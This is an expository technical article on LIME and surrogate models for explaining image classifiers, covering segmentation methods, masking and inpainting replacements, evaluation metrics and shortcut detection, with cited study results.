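# Simple models that imitate an image classifier, and representative examples for checking it

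## What a surrogate model is, and why examples are used to check a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a list of numbers, one for each category. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters using labelled pictures. The best-known collection of such pictures is ImageNet. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes its standard version as having about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so a network trained on it returns 1,000 numbers for every picture. For one photograph, Google's Inception network returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar",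 0.21 for "Labrador", and a total of 0.23 for the other 997 categories.

The network's parameters give no readable reason why it ranked "electric guitar" highest. A researcher can instead treat the network as a black box, using only the pictures that go in and the probabilities that come out, and check it in two ways. The first is to train a much simpler model to imitate the network's outputs and read that model as an explanation. The second is to have a person look through a small set of well-chosen pictures, with or without such explanations, and judge whether the network behaves sensibly on them.

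*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) combines the two. Its method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), supplied the guitar example above and has become a standard tool. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only black-box access, so the same procedure runs on any classifier, and a developer can use it to compare two networks of quite different design. However, LIME can only relate inputs to outputs, and doesn't show what happens in between.

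### Imitating a classifier

The simple model is usually linear. A linear model multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Suppose someone divides the guitar photograph into three regions (the neck of the guitar, its body, and the dog) and lets each z be 1 when its region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. An invented linear model for "electric guitar" might then be g(z) = 0.02 + 0.25z₁ + 0.08z₂ − 0.03z₃. With everything visible it gives 0.32, and with the neck hidden it gives 0.07. It is easy to see from the coefficients that the neck contributes most and that the dog counts slightly against the label. But the neck adds 0.25 whether or not the body is visible, so if the real network responds to the neck only when the body is visible too, no choice of coefficients will capture that. Large linear models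 are also hard to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even when they can see every weight.

A surrogate model is trained on the network's outputs rather than the true labels. The guitar in the photograph was acoustic, so ordinary training would use a target of 1 for "acoustic guitar" and 0 for everything else. A surrogate's targets are the network's outputs, which were 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.32 for "electric guitar". The idea is older than LIME, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) traces it to TREPAN, a 1995 method that extracted decision trees from neural networks. The paper also notes that existing methods for training trees or rule lists can train surrogates once the network's outputs replace the true labels.

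A good surrogate copies the network's mistakes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, concludes that agreement with the network and accuracy about the world need separate measurements, because a surrogate can agree perfectly with the network while reproducing all its errors and accidental associations. Someone checking a classifier wants these errors reproduced, since a surrogate that corrected them would hide them. Burger also distinguishes two kinds of target. A hard label keeps only the network's decision, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A soft target keeps the probability, which is what LIME for images normally uses.

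### Near one image, or everywhere

A local surrogate has to match the classifier only on altered versions of one image, while a global surrogate has to match it on all images. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the local task because it is far easier. A function that curves over its whole range may still look nearly straight close to one point. They acknowledged that a feature that matters near one image may not matter across the dataset, and vice versa. A surrogate that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they regarded finding one that people could still understand as an open problem for complex models.

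According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a single global surrogate can hide differences in how the classifier treats different groups of inputs. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Annexe 3* that the conflict between making a surrogate simple enough to understand and complex enough to be accurate is "seemingly unavoidable". There are exceptions outside image classification, such as Vidal and Ferry's algorithm, which turns a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) into a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. Surrogates for deep image networks are approximations, and Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that an approximate surrogate adds another layer that can itself be wrong.

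Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the compromise between closeness and simplicity as one objective. The explanation ξ(x) of the classifier's output on an image x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black-box classifier, or more exactly its probability for one category, because LIME explains "electric guitar" and "Labrador" separately. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models over the regions of the image, and g is one member of it. The term πₓ weights each altered image by its closeness to x. The loss L measures how badly g reproduces f, with errors on heavily weighted images counting the most. Ω(g) measures complexity, for instance the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree. "Argmin" means the g with the smallest total. Without πₓ, and with L taken over a whole collection of images, the same formula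 describes a global surrogate. In practice, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains, the software minimises only L, not the total, and the user sets the complexity beforehand by choosing how many features the explanation may contain.

To explain an image's classification, LIME first divides the image into regions, usually patches of adjoining, similar pixels called superpixels. It hides random subsets of the regions, for example behind flat grey, and runs the classifier on each altered image. It then weights the altered images by their closeness to the original and fits a linear model to the classifier's probabilities. The regions with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation, and they can change with the choice of regions or the details of the fit.

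### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

In the guitar photograph, LIME highlighted regions that included the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar". Ribeiro and colleagues found this reassuring because it made the wrong answer understandable. Molnar's chapter includes a similar example by Verena Haunschmid, who photographed a bowl of home-made bread. Inception labelled it "bagel" with probability 0.77, and she found the highlighted regions very reasonable, although the bread had no holes.

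Such an explanation can help someone decide whether to trust a prediction, as a doctor must before acting on a classifier's output for one scan. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish this from deciding whether to trust a model, which someone must do before putting the classifier into use on pictures that nobody has seen yet. A sensible explanation for one guitar photograph gives very little evidence about whether to trust the model.

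Developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples they set aside before training. This is good evidence of how the model will perform on new examples from the same source. But it can mislead when the source has a quirk, because the held-out examples share it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model could exploit the number in both training and validation, but the number would not help it in the clinic. They also mention cases where accuracy is the wrong target, such as a recommender that scores better by favouring clickbait but drives its readers away.

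Ribeiro and colleagues' own demonstration uses a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The researchers then trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. Choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have favored the original, which scored 94.0% against 88.6%, but the second version did better on a new collection of 819 web pages per class, scoring 69.0% against 57.3%.

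A shortcut is a feature, like "Posting", that predicts the label in the training data but not when the classifier is in use. Images contain many shortcuts, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds, objects that tend to appear together, and traces left by the recording equipment. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that uses the highway behind the car, and observe that nothing in ordinary training prevents this. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training tends to produce classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Training reduces an error score. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most of the examples, the error on those examples is close to zero, so they do little to push the network towards the features that define the category. The network then more or less memorises the few examples that lack the shortcut.

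This is still a problem in widely used data. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and many of the scans carry printed identification codes that differ by category. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, summarise earlier findings that these codes affect between 25% and 50% of predictions, and that strong recent models lose substantial accuracy when the codes are covered. Two classifiers can also perform equally well for different reasons. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two networks that both did well on a task involving glasses and found that they used different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. The same paper notes that when a classifier is poor, its errors mostly come from inadequate training or confusion between similar classes, so checking for shortcuts is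 most useful when accuracy is already high.

People can also check a classifier by looking at individual cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that these cases should come with explanations. In an earlier study they cite, people looked through many mistakes made by classifiers trained on the newsgroup data and still did not notice the data's serious problems. Similarly, a patient ID is much easier to notice at the top of a list of reasons for a prediction than in a table of raw data. One explained case can reveal a shortcut but cannot show that there are none, so they proposed showing a person as many explained predictions as that person is willing to examine, chosen to differ from one another and to cover the features that matter across the dataset. One of their tests used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the images.

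All of this depends on the explanations being right, which a person cannot easily tell by looking at them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that if the highlighted region is strange, the classifier may be flawed, or the explanation method may have failed on a sound classifier. If the region looks sensible, a faulty explanation may hide a bad classifier. The paper also cites evidence that people accept predictions more readily when an explanation is attached, often without examining it. So although the highlighted fretboard and bagel look reasonable, this is no evidence that the surrogate matched the network.

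### Measuring an explanation

There is no agreed test of explanation quality. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of it and sorted the measures into 41 groups. A few of them recur in work on LIME for images.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's, and the usual measure is R squared, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines as the proportion of the variance in the classifier's predictions that the surrogate accounts for:

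R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

The sums run over the perturbed images, and f̄ is the classifier's average output on them. If the classifier gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on four perturbed images and the surrogate gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the upper sum is 0.02, the lower one is 0.40, and R² is 0.95. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always giving the average. Some studies instead report the typical size of the error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses the root mean squared error, where lower is better. When the surrogate outputs only a category, the natural measure is how often the two models agree. Whatever the formula, Burger stresses that a fidelity score holds only for the inputs used to compute it, and that no universal threshold separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones.

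Consistency is how closely repeated runs of a method on the same image agree. LIME hides regions at random, so two runs can rank the regions differently. Telnoff and colleagues run it several times and average the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses Kendall's W, which summarises the agreement among all the runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and applies it only to the ten regions with the largest average weights, so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. A highly consistent method can still have low fidelity. For example, a method that ignored the classifier and always ranked the regions from left to right would be perfectly consistent.

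Insertion and deletion scores test the ranking on the classifier itself. For deletion, the tester hides the regions one at a time, from most to least important, and plots the classifier's probability after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the tester starts with a fully hidden image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both scores use only the order of the regions, so a surrogate can score well even if the sizes of its coefficients are badly wrong. Telnoff and colleagues add that neither score measures whether the regions mean anything to a human reader.

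## Dividing the image into regions and hiding them

LIME's surrogate has one coefficient for each region, so an explanation can separate two things only if they lie in different regions. Making every pixel its own region would give too many coefficients to read: 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Changing a single pixel is also unlikely to affect the output much, because most of the information in an image lies in the relationships between many pixels (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*).

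Once the regions exist, a mask becomes a perturbed image pixel by pixel. For a pixel in region j,

new value = z_j × original value + (1 − z_j) × replacement value

A pixel in region j keeps its original value when z_j is 1 and takes a replacement value when z_j is 0. The user has to decide which pixels belong to each region and what the replacement value should be. Both decisions can change the explanation a great deal.

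### Making the regions

Unless the user chooses otherwise, LIME's software divides the image with an algorithm called Quickshift. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, sets out its steps. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. It first gives each pixel p a density, which is high when many pixels nearby have a similar colour:

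P(p) = Σ exp( −(d_s² + d_c²) / 2k² )

The sum runs over the pixels in a square window around p. Here d_s is a pixel's distance from p in the image, d_c is its difference from p in colour, and k is a setting called the kernel size. Quickshift then links each pixel to the closest one with a higher density, measuring distance in both position and colour. It deletes any link longer than a second setting, the maximum distance, and each group of pixels that remain connected becomes a region.

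Quickshift finds the borders between differently coloured areas well, but it divides flat areas too finely. In a plain stretch of sky, slight noise in the pixels creates density peaks, and each peak can produce its own region. In one photograph, the algorithm cut a fairly uniform rectangle into 56 pieces. The user also can't know in advance how many regions will result. Garreau derived a rule of thumb that multiplying the settings by κ divides the number of regions by about κ², so doubling them leaves roughly a quarter as many. In flat areas, the number of regions also grows in proportion to the area, so a picture with twice the width and height gets about four times as many with the same settings.

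SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is the usual alternative, and here the user does choose the approximate number of regions. As Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) explain in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, it starts by spreading k centres evenly over the image at a spacing of S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. For 49 regions in a 224 by 224 image, the spacing is √(50,176/49) = 32 pixels. SLIC moves each centre slightly so that it does not sit on an edge, then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, using the distance

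D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² m² )

The algorithm recalculates each centre as the average position and colour of its pixels, then reassigns the pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres hardly move. The setting m controls how much position counts relative to colour. Raising m makes the regions more compact and similar in size, but they follow the colours less closely.

A regular grid is simpler still. A 7 by 7 grid divides the same image into 49 squares, each 32 pixels a side, whatever the picture shows. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a grid greatly reduces the computation needed to search for explanations, but that a method may miss some because the grid is rigid. The paper's own method starts with large random regions, refines them step by step, and combines the results of several random starts.

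Schallner and colleagues tested several ways of dividing microscope images of blood cells, using a network that detected malaria. They took 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly and compared LIME's top region with an area that people had marked as the sign of infection. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 means perfect overlap. Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. SLIC scored 0.96, and another algorithm, Compact-Watershed, scored 0.98. These figures overstate how well the tuned methods work, because the researchers chose the settings that maximised this score. Overlap with a human marking also does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the network, which might have used something else in the cell.

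Pihlgren and Främling tested how much it matters how an image is divided into regions, compared with the formula that converts the classifier's outputs into importance scores, which most papers emphasise. They tried more than 300 combinations of regions, masks and formulas on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, which took almost a billion runs of the classifiers. They scored each explanation with the deletion test, which depends on the classifier. They ran it twice, once hiding the least important pixels first and once the most important, and subtracted the second average probability from the first, so a higher score is better.

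With LIME's linear fit, changing from a 7 by 7 grid to SLIC raised the average score from 15.0% to 17.4%. Keeping the SLIC regions but replacing the linear fit with three rival formulas gave scores that only varied between 17.1% and 18.0%. A fourth formula scored 15.7%, but it was tested only with the weaker ways of choosing masks. Smoothing raised LIME's score with SLIC from 17.4% to 18.2%. It made each hidden region fade out towards its border and gave each pixel a weighted average of the scores of the regions around it, so that a pixel halfway between regions scoring 0.2 and 0.1 got 0.15.

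The number of masks made a bigger difference than any of this. With random masks, LIME's fit scored 6.8% with 50 masks, 24.1% with 400, and 25.8% with several thousand. The score was poor at 50 because 49 regions and a constant term make 50 unknowns, which 50 masks are barely enough to determine. So when a paper compares two explanation methods as released, the differences it finds may really come from their regions and numbers of masks. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether such scores reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

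### Regions that people recognise

Quickshift and SLIC don't recognise objects, so they can put half a guitar and part of a sofa in one region if the colours match, or cut a striped animal into dozens of pieces. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) addresses this by letting the user outline an area or upload an existing outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. The software then divides the inside and the outside separately, into as many regions as the user wants, so no region crosses the outline. This is useful for medical images, where a lesion with blurred borders easily ends up in the same superpixel as healthy skin.

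Hand-drawn regions also made the explanations less sensitive to noise in a test on ten images of handwritten digits. But Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people will not outline things they do not notice or do not expect to matter. This is a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts, which are usually things nobody expected the classifier to use.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) divides the image using a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data that people can apply to many tasks. It mainly uses Segment Anything (SAM), which finds the outlines of objects and their parts in almost any photograph. These outlines often overlap, as with a car and its door. The paper's method, DSEG-LIME, first discards outlines that enclose fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the door below the car. It then attaches any leftover pixels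 to the nearest large object and runs LIME on the large objects only. If the user wants more detail, a second run splits the most important objects into their parts. Apart from how the regions are made, LIME works as before.

They compared SAM's regions with those from four older algorithms, adjusted to give similar numbers of regions, on 100 ImageNet images and the EfficientNetB4 network. Each explanation used at most three regions. Hiding these regions changed the network's answer on 72 images with SAM, 39 with SLIC and 33 with Quickshift. Showing only these regions preserved the answer about as often with SAM (77 images) as with SLIC (74) or Compact-Watershed (79). The SAM explanations were also a little larger (0.17 on the paper's measure of size, against 0.15 for SLIC and 0.12 for Quickshift), which may explain part of SAM's advantage when the regions were hidden. On a test that removed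 the regions one by one, SAM did worse than SLIC with ordinary LIME (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better) but better with three modified versions of LIME.

In a study with 87 online participants and 20 of the images, people preferred explanations with SAM regions, rating them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for Quickshift. However, participants judged how well the explanations matched their own understanding of the picture and the predicted class, not how well they matched the way the network works. Knab and colleagues also expect their method to do worse on images whose meaningful parts take expert knowledge to identify.

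### When the evidence is split or diluted

There is a mathematical reason why the division matters so much. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied an artificial classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across p regions, hidden regions turn black, and each region is visible in a random half of the masks. All p regions are then visible together in a share 1/2^p of the masks, so this is the classifier's average output. Among the masks that show one particular region of the p, the average is 1/2^(p−1). When LIME gives all perturbed images about the same weight, the coefficient of a region is twice the difference between these two averages:

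2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

A shape inside a single region gives that region a coefficient of 1. If the shape crosses two regions, each gets 0.5, and if it crosses five, each gets about 0.06. The classifier depends completely on the shape in all of these cases, but with five regions the coefficients are so small that other regions could easily outrank them in a real network. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 perturbed images per run, and the coefficients matched the formula.

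The opposite problem occurs when a small feature shares a region with a lot of irrelevant background. Both problems are common in scanned documents, where meaning depends on blocks of text and their layout. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the RVL-CDIP documents and explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms. They chose these categories because the documents look alike and the network often confused them. They compared Quickshift and SLIC with regions made for documents, where each region was a box that text-recognition software drew around a block of text. They also tried plain grids and combinations of boxes and grids. They hid regions by turning them black.

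| Regions | Consistency (Spearman) | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
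| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion and came close to the best on the other two measures. But an R² of 0.557 means the surrogate failed to account for 44% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 78% when using SLIC.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to regions that match the structure of the page. This can't be the whole reason, since the most consistent explanations came from a grid of 16 squares that ignores that structure. A surrogate with fewer coefficients is easier to estimate from a given number of masks, and the researchers found that consistency fell as the number of regions rose. When they added a 30 by 10 grid to the text boxes, the explanations became less consistent than those from SLIC.

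The insertion and deletion scores also need careful interpretation. Quickshift scored badly on insertion but quite well on deletion, where it beat the 4 by 4 grid. Both of its curves stayed near zero, so the network's probability likely fell sharply as soon as a modest part of the page turned black, almost regardless of the order. Adding the rest of the page to the text boxes as one extra region lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, probably because with text boxes alone the paper around the text never turns black and the input always looks like a page. Some of the advantage of text boxes may therefore come from gentler perturbation rather than a better ranking.

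The printed identification codes are the known shortcut in this dataset. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71st, so someone looking at the top few regions would have missed it. The researchers attribute this to the code's small size, which causes SLIC to merge it with the blank paper around it.

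The sample is small, and nobody separately confirmed that the network relied on the code in each of the 15 documents. But the proportion, a quarter of the sample, is in line with earlier estimates of how often these codes affect predictions, so SLIC probably hid a real shortcut. Text boxes suit this case because the shortcut consists of text. They would not isolate a logo or a stain on the scanner glass, so someone who doesn't yet know what the shortcut is should try several divisions.

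Some features cannot be isolated in one region, however the image is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so hiding any one region leaves it visible in the others. At best, the surrogate can spread small coefficients across the whole picture, but these don't identify colour as the feature that mattered. The same difficulty arises with an object's position, orientation, or relation to another object.

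Testing such properties requires editing the image in other ways. The LIMEcraft tool lets the user recolour, rotate, enlarge or move an outlined area and run the classifier again. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a mole, which a skin classifier had labelled "melanocytic nevi" with a probability of 55%. After they changed the colour, the classifier labelled it a harmless keratosis with a probability of 99.8%. When they enlarged it instead, the top label became melanoma, with 53%. Highlighted regions would only have shown where the mole was, not how its colour and size affected the label.

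### What replaces a hidden region

A network needs a value for every pixel and has no way to mark one as missing, so software can only hide a region by painting something else over it. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, LIME by default fills each hidden region with that region's average colour. The user can instead choose one fixed colour for all hidden regions, such as black or grey.

Images with hidden regions look very different from the photographs the network was trained on. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) greyed out random regions of 200 photographs to make 100,000 images, which they gave to a ResNet-50. For about 20.5% of these images, the network's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom with a ruffled grey surface. The original photographs showed many different things, but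 the grey patches gave them a similar pattern, and the network responded to that pattern.

Hiding regions with grey patches distorts the explanation, because LIME attributes any fall in probability to the loss of what was in those regions. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the network recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Greying out part of the car reduced this to 0.391, while greying out parts of the background and leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. The larger fall probably occurred because the network had never seen a freight car surrounded by grey shapes, but LIME would treat it as evidence that the background mattered more than the car. If nearly every perturbed image gets a probability close to zero, the surrogate also has very little variation to learn from, and its coefficients depend heavily on which masks happened to be sampled.

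The two researchers measured this more directly by moving a single grey square of 53 by 53 pixels across 1,000 images. Even when the square was entirely outside the object, the probability changed by 0.09 on average. When they filled the square with realistic content instead, the change was 0.04.

Someone can also exploit the network's odd behaviour on perturbed images to deceive. Hryniewska and colleagues note that a biased classifier can be built to behave differently on these images, so that its explanations look harmless. These explanations are therefore weak evidence when the supplier may be dishonest.

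A replacement can also fail to remove the evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds and covered each bird exactly, using an automatic outline. An Inception-v3 network had classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still classified 26.4% correctly when they blurred the bird, and 13.3% when they painted it grey. Both figures are far above chance for a network with 1,000 categories. Some of the information must have come from the silhouette, which is still visible when the bird is painted grey, and some may have come from the habitat.

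Filling a region with its own average colour has a related weakness. If the region is already nearly uniform, the fill barely changes it, so the classifier's output barely changes either. In Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, the region's coefficient depends on the difference between the average output with the region visible and the average over all masks. If hiding the region doesn't change the output, that difference is close to zero, however important the region is. For example, LIME could give uniformly white snow behind a wolf a small coefficient even if the classifier relied on it, because the snow's average colour is also white.

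Changing the replacement colour does not reliably solve this. *Inpainting Insights*, by Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, tried eight rules for choosing the colour on a photograph that the network labelled "band-aid". They included black, the average colour of the region, of the whole image and of the neighbouring regions, and the median colour along the image's border. Some rules helped on particular images, but LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important region of this one. The paper attributes this to replacements that resemble the original colour and outlines that reveal what was there.

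Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tried milder changes that also occur in ordinary photographs. They blurred the selected regions, added noise to them, or lowered their contrast. They compared LIME's explanation of a clean picture with its explanation of a degraded copy. With LIME's usual measure of closeness, the two explanations were at least as similar as under standard LIME when the change to the regions matched the distortion in the copy. But this only tests whether explanations stay the same under distortion. The bird experiment suggests that blurring leaves a good deal of evidence in place, so a blurred region may consistently get too small a coefficient.

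### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting software fills a gap in a picture with invented content that fits the surroundings, so in principle it can remove an object without leaving a grey patch or a silhouette. When Agarwal and Nguyen inpainted the birds, the network classified only 8.9% of the images correctly. Random noise removed more of the evidence, reducing accuracy to 4.4%, but it looks nothing like a natural photograph.

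LIME-G is a version of LIME that fills hidden regions using an inpainting network called DeepFill instead of grey. It was slightly better than LIME at locating the labelled object, with an error rate of 26.55% against 28.05%. It also improved the deletion score from 0.1355 to 0.1171, but the saliency score showed no real difference.

*Inpainting Insights* (July 2026) updates the idea under the name LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability). It replaces DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting network that fills large gaps better. LILI also enlarges each hidden region by a few pixels on every side before inpainting, because superpixels often miss the outermost pixels of an object and LaMa can reconstruct the object from them. In one example, LaMa painted three hidden rose hips back in, but they disappeared with the larger mask.

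To measure realism, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes two sets of images through an Inception network and compares the activations near the end of it, 2,048 numbers per image. If the real images have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the perturbed ones μ′ and Σ′, then

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace( Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½ )

An FID of 0 means the two sets of images have the same averages and the same pattern of variation. The researchers compared 10,000 real images with 50,000 perturbed versions of them. The FID was 30.5 for LIME's flat colours, 6.7 for LILI's images and 56.5 for LIME-G's. LIME-G's older inpainting network did worse than flat colours on this measure, so generated content is not automatically realistic.

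They then tested the explanations on 100 ImageNet images, using the saliency score. This takes the smallest rectangle that contains the important regions, enlarges it to full size, and runs the classifier on it:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(f)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image and f is the classifier's probability for the enlarged crop. Lower scores are better, and the score falls as the crop gets smaller or the probability gets higher. A crop of 20% of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39, and a crop of 10% with a probability of 0.6 scores −1.79. On average LILI scored −1.816 when it enlarged the hidden regions by three pixels, and −1.766 when it did not. LIME scored −1.625, and LIME-G scored between −1.637 and −1.744 depending on the enlargement.

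This is a modest improvement. Scores varied far more between images than the average scores did between methods, and the middle half of LILI's scores spanned about 1.07. Enlarging the regions by eight pixels gave a score of −1.692, so enlarging them more does not always help. The saliency score also favours compact evidence. If a classifier uses the background all around an object, a correct explanation needs a large rectangle, which the score penalises.

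LILI's explanations were slightly less consistent than LIME's. Over ten runs per image, Kendall's W averaged 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. The paper suggests that LILI is less consistent because an inpainting network fills a region differently depending on which other regions are hidden, while LIME always fills a given region with the same colour. A linear surrogate can't represent this added variation. Enlarged regions also spill over into their neighbours.

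Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, with LIME-G more consistent than LIME. Their 2019 study explained a ResNet-50 using 500 masks per run, whereas the 2026 study explained an Inception-v3 with LIME's default settings and compared only the top ten regions. In the 2019 study, LIME-G's advantage was greater with 150 regions than with 50, which is consistent with grey patches doing the most harm when there are few masks per coefficient. Given these conflicting results, it is unclear whether inpainting generally makes explanations more or less consistent.

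Inpainting may have a deeper problem when the goal is to find shortcuts, because the network is meant to continue the surroundings. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow and LILI hides one patch of snow, LaMa will probably paint more snow, and the patch will get a small coefficient for the same reason as with the average colour. This matters less when a mask hides all the snow, but random masks rarely do. Inpainting also failed in a different way when Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in the whole background around a bird, and it added feathers and beaks. Inpainting is thus best suited to testing whether a distinct object matters. For a suspicious background, it makes sense to run LIME again with a strongly contrasting fill colour and look for regions whose coefficients change.

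### Computing cost

Running the classifier on every perturbed image takes up most of LIME's computing time, so the time grows in proportion to the number of masks. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network. In *Inpainting Insights*, LIME took an average of 4.4 seconds for an Inception network on a modern graphics processor, while LIME-G took about 9 seconds and LILI between 12.1 and 12.6. LILI typically needs 1,000 inpainted images per explanation, so inpainting adds about 8 thousandths of a second per image. The researchers chose LaMa partly for its speed, since newer inpainting models produce better pictures but take much longer.

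Making the regions also takes time. In tests by Knab and colleagues, which used only 256 masks but a different network and processor, a complete explanation took 16.1 seconds with SLIC, 28.5 with SAM and 28.6 with Quickshift, LIME's default.

At the 2016 speed, explaining 100 images would have taken nearly 17 hours. At 4.4 seconds each, it takes a little over 7 minutes, and LILI takes about 21. For a classifier of this size, a developer can easily repeat the explanations with several kinds of regions and replacements and see which results persist. Pihlgren and Främling warn that for much larger networks even a few hundred runs may be too many for a single explanation, although they think the computation could be worthwhile in fields such as medical diagnosis.

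## Fitting the linear model and reading its coefficients

Once the user has chosen the regions and their replacement, the remaining settings are the number of masks, their weights and the type of regression. For images, the LIME software's documentation gives defaults of 1,000 masks, weights based on cosine distance with a kernel width of 0.25, and ridge regression. These settings affect what a coefficient means because it is a kind of average over the masks.

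### Masks and weights

LIME hides each region independently with probability 1/2, so a typical perturbed image has about half its regions hidden. Hiding one region at a time would take far fewer queries, but it misses evidence that appears more than once in the image.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example from text, with words in place of regions. A classifier read a description of a stroke patient and gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01, because the signs of a stroke were redundant, and the five words with the largest effects included "glasses" and "arrived". LIME, which removed random combinations of words, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest.

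The more of the original a perturbed image shows, the more it counts in the fit. If k of the d regions are visible, the weight is

π = exp( −D² / 2ν² ), where D = 1 − √(k/d)

D is the cosine distance between the mask and a list of d ones, which stands for the original image, and ν is the kernel width of 0.25. The original has a weight of 1, an image with half its regions hidden has 0.50, and one with every region hidden has 0.0003. The weight depends only on the number of hidden regions, so hiding a region that fills half the picture lowers it as much as hiding a tiny one.

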